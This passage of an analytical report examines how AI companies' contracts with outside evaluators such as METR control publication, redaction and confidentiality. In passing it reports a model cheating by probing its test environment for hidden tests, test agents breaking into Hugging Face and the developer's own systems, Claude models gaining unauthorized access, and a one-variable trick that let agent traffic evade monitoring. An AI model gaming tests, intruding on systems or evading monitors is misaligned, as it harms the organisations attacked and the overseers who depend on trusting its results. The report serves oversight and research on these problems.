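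The company can then suspend her account. OpenAI may do this if a customer violates the agreement or its policies, and without prior notice where reasonably necessary. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that the customer has broken its rules, and it can also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. Suspension prevents the researcher from running further tests or studying the next model, but it does not withdraw a published paper. The terms do not show how often the companies use these powers against researchers.

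Large damages are less of a threat than in the drug disputes. Anthropic's terms generally limit what each party can owe the other to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A researcher who spent $800 on testing would be liable for far less than the millions that Immune Response demanded from UCSF. OpenAI's agreement has a similar limit but lifts it for "gross negligence or willful misconduct", which the company could allege against someone who knowingly bypassed a safeguard. Both companies can also seek a court order against a customer, including one to stop the disclosure of confidential information.

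OpenAI and Anthropic can both change their terms during a study. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes it considers material, unless the law requires a faster change. It treats continued use as acceptance. Anthropic's changes normally take effect after 30 days and do not apply retroactively. Under a sponsored research agreement, by contrast, the sponsor cannot change the publication clause without the university's consent.

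Google's cloud terms may restrict the publication of benchmark results. Some software suppliers use what database researchers call a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish performance tests without the supplier's consent. In *DeWitt Clause*, an undated post on a Google discussion forum, a customer reads Google Cloud's general service terms as requiring written consent to publish benchmarks of Cloud Spanner, a database. This is one customer's interpretation and does not concern AI models, so it is weak evidence about papers on Gemini. A researcher who uses Gemini through Google Cloud should still look for a benchmarking clause, because it could give Google a right to approve publication even if the results contain nothing confidential.

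### Free credits and early access

Companies also give researchers free use of their models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, for any of the company's publicly available models. OpenAI asks applicants to read the sharing policy but does not ask for the right to review their papers. Recipients remain bound by OpenAI's usage policies, and the program does not offer an exemption in advance. A safety researcher who thinks OpenAI has suspended her by mistake can appeal.

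The August 2026 rules of Anthropic's AI for Science Program also have no clause on reviewing or approving papers. Recipients have other obligations, such as taking part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may use their names and photographs in its publicity. University researchers must confirm that they have obtained any consent they need from their university, but the university gets a chance to read the terms this way only if the researcher realizes she needs to ask.

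Anthropic can cancel the program at its sole discretion, and recipients give up the right to seek a court order, as far as the law allows. A researcher who lost credits halfway through a study would have little recourse. Both companies also choose which applications to support, so they can influence what researchers study without interfering with a finished paper.

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to models that were not yet public, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited participants to safety research and let the company review their prompts and the models' answers. OpenAI could also end access without notice. The terms had no publication clause, and the company's general business terms covered confidentiality.

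If a researcher in this program found that o3-mini gave dangerous advice and wanted to publish the finding before the model's release, she could argue that she owned the model's answers and that nothing in the terms required approval. OpenAI could reply that the abilities of an unreleased model were technical information that she should reasonably have understood to be confidential. The *Business Terms* also incorporated any other guidelines OpenAI provided in writing, so the company might have been able to impose a publication rule by sending one. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, do not settle the question, because their section on early-access services disclaims warranties but does not mention publication or confidentiality.

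| Type of access | Company review of papers | Main ways access can end early |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI account, May 2025 agreement | None stated | Suspension for breaking the agreement or policies, or for a security emergency |
| Anthropic account | None stated | Suspension for suspected violations; termination on 30 days' notice |
| OpenAI research credits | None stated | Suspension for breaking OpenAI's policies |
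| Anthropic AI for Science credits | None stated | Cancellation of the program at Anthropic's discretion |
| OpenAI early access, 2024 | None stated, but confidentiality is unclear | OpenAI can stop access without notice |

### What OpenAI's evaluation contracts require

OpenAI lets some evaluators test early versions of a model, or versions with fewer safeguards. Some can also read the model's reasoning as it works through a task. In return, the evaluators sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts.

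The publication excerpt lets an evaluator (the "Supplier") use its own work for research and academic publication on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and the evaluator must submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The approval requirement applies even if the report contains nothing confidential, and OpenAI can block a report by not answering.

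The definition of confidential information covers most of what an evaluator would want to report. In the publication excerpt, it includes unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator created or discovered by using them. Another excerpt lists the evaluator's work product as confidential without limiting this to work on unreleased models. This has the same effect as the words "or developed by" in the coating example.

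The contract terms are also confidential. An evaluator bound by that excerpt would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers exactly what it had agreed to, unless OpenAI had already made the terms public. OpenAI made some of them public when it published the excerpts.

Another, more generous excerpt exempts results in a noncommercial research paper from confidentiality if they come from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available, or if OpenAI has approved them in writing. It also ends confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret. OpenAI could argue that the detailed behavior of an unreleased model is a trade secret, so the two-year limit may not help with the results that matter most.

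This excerpt probably comes from a different agreement, since it refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" instead of a "Supplier", and to "Proprietary Information" instead of "Confidential Information". It also has an exception for independently developed information, which the stricter confidentiality excerpt lacks. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and does not identify who signed which terms, so an evaluator may have had the exemption, the stricter definition or some negotiated combination.

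None of the excerpts sets a deadline for OpenAI's review or lists the grounds on which it may refuse approval, though the full contracts may. In the accompanying text, OpenAI says it reviews for "both confidentiality and factual accuracy". It is reasonable for the company to comment on accuracy, since evaluators make mistakes and it knows its model well. But whether a model deceived its tester or merely made an error can be a matter of interpretation, and a company with an approval right could insist on its own interpretation.

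OpenAI has a stronger case for requiring its approval before publication than a drug company has for suppressing a finished trial. An evaluator may learn the launch date or training methods of a model that competitors have not seen, and a version with fewer safeguards may produce instructions that nobody should publish. OpenAI also offers to pay evaluators regardless of their results. It summarizes their work in its system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and has let several evaluators publish separately. But OpenAI could address the confidentiality and safety concerns by removing particular information, without having power over the evaluator's conclusions.

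Some outside reviewers may never write a report of their own. OpenAI has asked subject-matter experts to try biology scenarios and record their judgments in surveys, which it used in its system cards. When it released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the worst harm someone could do by retraining the model. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. This record is more useful to readers than a statement that experts had reviewed the work, though OpenAI still wrote it.

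### An example of testing before release

Suppose an evaluator who has signed a contract containing the publication excerpt tests two versions of a model in May. OpenAI plans to release the first on 1 July. The second has no safeguards, and OpenAI never intends to release it.

1. On 15 June the evaluator asks to publish. Neither version is public, so all the results are confidential. It can warn OpenAI about a danger but cannot warn the public before the launch without permission.
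2. On 15 July the first version is public. The excerpt defines an unreleased model by its status on the proposed publication date, so results from this version no longer count as confidential under that definition. Results from the version without safeguards still do, and will for as long as OpenAI keeps it private.
3. The evaluator must still submit the whole report for approval, including the results from the released version.

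If the same contract also had the stricter definition of confidential information, the results from the released version would remain confidential because they would count as the evaluator's work product. An agreement with the exemption for generally available versions would let the evaluator publish those results in a noncommercial paper without approval, unless another clause required approval.

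The evaluator could also open an ordinary account after 1 July and repeat the tests. This would measure how often the public model gives wrong answers, but it would not reproduce what the evaluator learned from the version without safeguards or from internal information. The contract might still prevent the evaluator from using that information to design the new tests.

### METR's notes on OpenAI's approval

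METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models' capabilities and risks, has tested several OpenAI models before release. OpenAI lists METR's GPT-5 report among the evaluators' works that it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy before publication. METR's reports on two later models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, open with a note on independence. In both cases, OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval of this post" because the company had shared sensitive information.

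The communications team's involvement is notable because, while a legal team can look for trade secrets, a communications team is normally responsible for the company's public image.

In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidentiality and intellectual property problems, not approving conclusions about safety. The review led to no changes in METR's "conclusions, takeaways or tone", and to no other changes that METR considered problematic. METR could freely publish the parts of the evaluation that relied only on information that had become public, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

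METR understood the review more narrowly than OpenAI, whose description includes checking factual accuracy. The difference may not have mattered in practice, but an informal understanding offers little protection if the company's staff change or a report is especially damaging.

The published report contains unwelcome findings. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same basic test setup. In some cases the model exploited the test environment to learn about hidden tests. The cheating made METR's main measurement, the time horizon, unreliable. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure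 robust.

Because the time horizon was so uncertain, METR relied partly on the general trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It was also somewhat reassured by internal incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to it, which suggested that the company's monitoring could detect misbehavior. OpenAI's legal power over publication therefore covered some of the judgments that mattered most to readers. OpenAI did not use that power to remove the account of cheating, but readers see only the reports that OpenAI approved, and METR's assurance about the review appeared in a post that also needed approval.

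Readers of METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report can see its conclusion but cannot judge all the evidence for it, because some is confidential. METR based its assessment partly on assurances from OpenAI, for example that the company had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It summarized these in a table and stated that it had not independently verified them. One assurance supported METR's assumption that time horizons would stay below 20 hours over the following six months, but METR wrote only that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions".

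METR nonetheless considers it valuable for companies to share technical details with evaluators in confidence, and reasonable for companies to check evaluators' reports for accidental disclosures. Without some confidentiality, METR might have had to judge GPT-5.6 Sol using only its own unreliable measurement.

### The FrontierMath contract

A contract can also allow researchers to publish their results but restrict them from disclosing who paid for the work. In November 2024, the research organization Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. It did not disclose OpenAI's support until December, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported the model's score on the problems.

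In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding and its access to much of the problem set. He regretted not negotiating harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

To interpret o3's score, readers needed to know that OpenAI, which reported it, had been able to see many of the benchmark's questions and answers. That does not mean OpenAI trained the model on them. The restriction resembles Coca-Cola's term on naming it as the funder, but a researcher who builds a test for a company should keep the right to disclose both the company's funding and its access to the test.

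### Confidentiality for Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms for one unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected organizations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing. The original terms required these partners to keep their findings inside the program, according to Quartz (2026).

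In May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and, at their own discretion, share findings, practices, tools and code. Babu (2026) reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that partners could share with recipients including other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Partners still had to follow responsible-disclosure norms, which usually means reporting a flaw to the software's maintainers and giving them time to fix it before publishing the details.

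Accounts differ on who wanted the original restrictions and why they ended. Anthropic told Reuters that the program had never had a specific nondisclosure agreement, and that partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), published by Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, describes nondisclosure agreements that had stopped participants from sharing urgent warnings, and presents the change as following a letter from him. Quartz dates that letter to Monday 18 May, but Babu reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the change the week before. On those dates, the letter did not start the change, though it may have added to existing pressure.

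The partners had plausible reasons for secrecy. A bank that finds a security flaw in its own systems does not want attackers to learn about it before the bank fixes it. But other companies using the same software may have the same flaw, and they cannot fix it if they do not know about it. Letting each partner decide what to share, subject to disclosure norms, addresses both concerns better than a general ban.

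The change is narrower than a right to publish evaluations of Mythos. The partners were mainly using the model to examine software, and finding a flaw in a web browser is different from finding that the model itself behaves dangerously. Babu described the permission as covering findings "developed through the program", which might include both, but Anthropic's public explanation concerns sharing vulnerabilities. A partner that wanted to publish a critical assessment of the model would need to check its own agreement.

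## Publication terms for AI companies' internal data

Testing a model does not show how people use it, how closely its developer monitors it, or why something went wrong inside the company. To learn these things, an outsider needs records that only the company holds. Those records can contain users' private conversations and details of unreleased research, so the company has good reason to check what an outsider publishes from them.

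In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave outsiders some internal data. Most of the agreements let the company redact specified information from a report but not block the whole report, although OpenAI's evaluation contracts require its written approval before publication. The companies also had other kinds of control, such as limiting the questions or withdrawing from the study.

### Anthropic's usage-data pilot

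In February 2026 Anthropic began working with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, all of which wanted to study how people use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic (2026) believes that no outsiders had previously run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

The researchers wrote questions, such as what type of guidance a person was asking for, and a tool called Anthropic Insights had Claude answer them for every conversation in a sample. The tool then grouped similar answers into clusters and dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Each research group received the descriptions and sizes of the clusters from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May, but never saw the conversations themselves.

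Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes agreements that let the company review research groups' work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups were otherwise free to publish, even if their findings were inconvenient for Anthropic.

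A company could interpret the privacy ground broadly enough to block embarrassing results, but Anthropic has published a detailed list of what it counts as a privacy harm. The list includes revealing an identifiable company's unannounced product plans. It explicitly excludes unflattering findings about users in general, such as that many people ask Claude how to cheat on their partners.

Accuracy is harder to define. Anthropic says it checked the write-ups' descriptions of the methods, the tool and the data, and asked for some corrections to descriptions of the tool. But the clusters are Claude's interpretations, and Anthropic warns that they can exaggerate problems, for example by labeling a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". If a group reported that a tenth of conversations showed overconfidence, Anthropic could object that the question forced Claude to find a fault in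 every conversation. This might be a fair scientific criticism, but it would also spare the company an awkward result. Anthropic describes no procedure for settling such a dispute.

Anthropic had more control over the data than over the papers. Its staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and its Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot, made the final decision on what to share. Anthropic redacted clusters that described how users got around Claude's safeguards, but shared most of those describing what users were trying to do. It gave the researchers a brief reason for each change.

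| Group | Conversations studied | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai chats | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai chats | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code, a programming tool | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford figures because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters. Its suspicion may well have been right, but Oxford could not check the answers against the conversations. The groups had tested their questions on a public collection of AI chats, and some that worked there failed on Claude users' chats. Anthropic's own researchers can revise a question many times over several weeks, but the outside groups could not because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

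The researchers had about 60 days to analyze the data and share a first write-up, but Anthropic mentions no time limit for its own review. When it announced the pilot's results in August, Oxford and METR were still finishing their write-ups, so the company described some of their early findings before they did.

Anthropic says it drafted a collaboration agreement with each partner, but doesn't say whether Stanford and Oxford signed as universities or their laboratories accepted the terms themselves. Stanford usually limits review to 90 days, so its contract staff would presumably have asked for a limit if they had read an agreement without one.

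Anthropic also published the exact outputs the three groups received. This may protect the researchers more than the agreements do, because the company can hardly claim that data it has put online are confidential. Other scientists can use the data to check a write-up or reach a different conclusion.

Anthropic still decides who can study these conversations, and a researcher whose proposal it declines has no other way to study them. It chose three groups it already had relationships with and paid for the runs. It found the program slow and expensive, and is now considering whether to expand it.

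### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is about whether a group of the AI agents that companies use internally could start running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

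METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The four companies received a draft of the public report one week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information, but none of the companies had a right to approve the report.

METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain reports for approval. But in June it still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

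Each company could also leave the project silently, for any reason, until it first approved any of its non-public information for publication. By then it could have read METR's private report about it, so a company that disliked the report could keep the findings from the public by withdrawing, even though it had no veto over the public report. The other companies' results would still have appeared.

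METR let companies withdraw without public disclosure, partly to maintain its working relationships with them. Outsiders would not have known about a withdrawal, so the list of four participants does not by itself show that no fifth company took part and left. Unpublished drug trials were similarly hard to detect before public registries existed. METR could have avoided this problem by announcing the participants at the start, though some companies might then have refused to join.

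Companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledges was subjective. Companies removed some interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mark those removals.

METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its dependence on the companies affected the report. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment.

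A careful author would cut a weak and irrelevant claim anyway, so readers probably lost little from that choice. They lost more from the lack of comparisons, because a regulator reading about weak monitoring would want to know which company had it, and a company has less reason to improve if the report does not single it out. One reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The companies benefited from being able to point to an outside assessment, but any of them could have managed without it.

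### OpenAI's limits on an incident investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports the terms of the investigation in detail.

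The agreement set seven questions on matters such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post on investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The question was reasonable, but the answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

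The agreement left out three other topics from METR's earlier post:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behavior had arisen in training.

It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

The investigation was also limited to a short period. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June, but almost all the agent records it read dated from 7 July or later, so the difference mattered little. The end date mattered more, because the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning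 and collaboration*. Related behavior during training, which went back to May, was also out of scope.

OpenAI selected the data. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 records of individual agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out in its second draft that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then invited the team back and provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 records, and the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers as well.

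Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long. With so little time, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors the investigators sometimes missed at first. These agents mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

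OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, which covers most of what an investigator learns from internal records. Read literally, the terms would have let OpenAI reduce the report to little more than a description of the agreement. The coating laboratory in the earlier example faced the same risk because its contract defined all its results as confidential.

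In practice OpenAI removed much less. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

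Beyond the redactions, METR made corrections in response to OpenAI's feedback, as well as edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". By METR's account, OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report had not affected its tone. Changes in emphasis can matter as much as redactions, because many people read only the summary of a 91-page report. METR did not publish the earlier drafts, so readers cannot tell how much the emphasis changed.

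METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It says this worry affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. This gives a company influence that no contract mentions. An investigator who loses access to OpenAI's records has no other source for them, whereas a university that offends a sponsor can look for another.

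METR took no payment from OpenAI, following its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. Because METR used the models to analyze OpenAI's own data, this probably created less of a conflict of interest than a fee would have, but it made the size of the analysis depend on how much free use OpenAI provided.

Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation while controlling access, redactions and any future invitations. Some wanted a law requiring companies to give neutral investigators the kind of access that official accident investigators have after a serious enough incident. Others answered that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data, and that a limited outside report was much better than the company's account alone.

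The critics are right about the choice of questions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the work a third-party assessment and promises an independent report, but METR did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was out of scope. The investigation did not confirm what OpenAI said about its safeguards or its response. This limit on scope resembles the energy companies' control over which university research proposals went ahead. The criticism is weaker on the seven agreed questions, because METR reached its own conclusions and explained the limits of its evidence at length.

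### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a company's own argument about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages removed and has given METR access to unredacted versions. METR can therefore tell readers, who cannot check for themselves, whether the missing text would have changed their view of the risk.

In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's first such report and found that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions on balance. Anthropic had also accurately indicated where it had removed text.

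In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published reviews of both the February and March versions, with an appendix explaining how its assessment had changed. METR (2026) also judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope.

In a more critical review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on non-public evidence from its previous review, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again published both the original and the updated review. Publishing both lets readers see a criticism even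 if the company later fixes the problem, and makes it harder for a company to have a complaint quietly removed during review.

In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a critical review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They state that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of their text. They made minor changes in response to the company's feedback but did not change any conclusions during its review, and the company made no redactions.

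The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review learned of this conclusion but could not judge the withheld examples for themselves.

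Anthropic's decision not to use its veto here is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how often the company would use one. If Anthropic had blocked an earlier review, the public might never have heard of it, just as the surveys of published drug trials missed any trials that sponsors had blocked from publication.

Anthropic's model Claude criticized another omission from the same risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company removed an entire incident that Claude had judged among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models were behaving as intended. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms of the report fair but published the report anyway. A company can often protect its secrets and still tell readers what kind of incident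 occurred by publishing a summary without technical details.

### Wider access and heavier redaction

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also gave them company hardware and office space. Under this arrangement, the company has no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). METR's October review appeared five days later but was done under the older terms because METR had agreed to it before the announcement.

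Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, says the arrangement raises questions about independent oversight and transparency. People who work in a company's offices may come to share its assumptions or hesitate to embarrass colleagues they see every day. But they can also find records they would not have known to ask for, so the company has less control over which evidence they see.

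Under the broader access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from two November publications, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

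The other publication was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

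Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. But much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and readers who cannot see it have to accept the evaluator's interpretation without knowing whether another expert would have reached a different one.

The assessment still showed how close Anthropic's estimated speedup from AI was to a factor of two, which the public report had not. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators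 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, though the public statement was technically consistent with that figure.

| METR's publication | Could the company block it? | What the company could remove | What METR reported about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw silently beforehand | Its own non-public information | Only those highly relevant to the conclusions |
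| OpenAI investigation, August 2026 | No such right mentioned | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Those important to the conclusions, in wording agreed with OpenAI where possible |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Yes | Anything | Anthropic made none |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | No such right mentioned | Any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed, with a table describing the gaps |

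Anthropic could have blocked the October review but removed nothing from it, whereas it removed a great deal from the November assessment. The difference is probably that the October reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, while the November team had seen far more sensitive material. A right to redact all non-public information becomes more powerful as an evaluator's access improves, because it covers more of what the evaluator knows.

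### Anthropic's incident investigation

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would investigate four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had already disclosed three of them. While assembling records for METR, it found a set that its first search had missed, which led it to the fourth incident. The outside investigation therefore had an effect before METR published anything.

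The announced terms are broader than OpenAI's in several respects. METR may read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

The announcement does not say what Anthropic can redact, whether it can stop publication, or how the two sides would settle a disagreement. METR may not be free to publish everything that employees are allowed to tell it. METR does not appear to have published the access terms for this investigation. The terms it disclosed for its November assessment may be a guide, but that was a separate project, and a company may want to remove different things from an account of its models' attacks on other organizations. If the initial eight-week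 period began when the parties signed, it would have ended by late November, unless they extended it.

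## Whether AI access agreements meet the university standard

A researcher with an ordinary OpenAI or Anthropic account is freer to publish than most people who get special access to those companies' models or records. The table applies the four tests of the university standard to each kind of agreement. "Partly" means a term meets the test for only some information. "Unknown" means nobody has published the relevant term.

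| Agreement | Fixed time limit | Limited grounds | Results not confidential | Researcher decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account for a released model (OpenAI, Anthropic) | No review | No review | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-release testing (OpenAI's contract excerpts) | Unknown | No | No | No |
| Usage data (Anthropic's 2026 pilot) | Unknown | No | Mostly | Unknown |
| Company-level review (Frontier Risk Report, May 2026) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, unless the company withdrew first |
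| Company-level review (METR on Anthropic, October 2026) | Unknown | No | No | No |
| Company-level review (METR on Anthropic, November 2026) | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Incident investigation (OpenAI, August 2026) | Unknown | Partly | No | Apparently, apart from redactions |
| Incident investigation (Anthropic, announced September 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

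The ordinary accounts meet the university standard because the companies do not ask to see papers. This is weaker protection than a promise in a signed contract, since either company can change its standard terms on about 30 days' notice.

Most of the unknowns concern time. The only deadline on record gave four companies a week to read a draft of the Frontier Risk Report. Before that, each company had to approve the use of its non-public information, apparently with no time limit. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), companies usually grant this kind of access through custom contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence when an assessment appears and what it covers. University contracts are often confidential too, but anyone can read Stanford's or Toronto's policy and learn which terms the university would refuse.

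### Review for accuracy

OpenAI reviews evaluators' reports for factual accuracy, and Anthropic did the same in its usage-data pilot. A university would treat a sponsor's comments on accuracy as advice, not as grounds for holding a paper back.

Some corrections from the company are useful because only the company can tell when an evaluator has named the wrong version of a model or described a safeguard as switched on when it was off. UMass Chan Medical School assesses clinical AI products, and its *Reports, remediation and reassessment* allows applicants to check a draft only for facts about the system, its configuration, the workflow and the test conditions. Applicants gain no control over the clinical ratings, and the assessment criteria do not change.

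Under this rule, OpenAI could correct a wrong release date in a report, but not a judgment that a model's answer was deceptive. Anthropic could correct a description of its analysis tool, but not a research group's view that users' conversations showed overconfidence. Some disputes would still be hard to classify, such as whether a test gave the model a fair chance to succeed.

Evaluators and companies need a way to settle those disputes, or at least to show them to readers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) suggests that the evaluator publish unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. The company could also publish its own response. Readers would then see the company's objection, but the company could not force the evaluator to accept it. OpenAI's published terms instead require the evaluator to get the same written approval whether OpenAI objects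 to a fact or to an interpretation.

### Whose information a finding is

Several agreements let the company remove its own non-public information. This resembles the university standard, but university contracts separate what the sponsor supplied from what the laboratory found. That separation is harder to make when the researcher is studying the company itself.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws, in which changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) could make an agent's traffic pass as something other than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The monitoring covered only traffic labeled as Claude Code, so it missed the relabeled traffic.

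The monitoring code was Anthropic's information, but METR discovered the flaw in it. Under a contract that met the university standard, Anthropic could delete the name of the setting, but METR could still report that one small change defeated the monitoring. A company with a right to redact any non-public information could delete both the name and the finding. The flaw became public, so Anthropic either had no such right or chose not to use it.

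This is why the table marks many agreements "partly" on grounds and results. It marks the Hugging Face investigation "no" on results because METR clearly had the right to disclose only the investigation's general scope and terms.

### A finding before and after release

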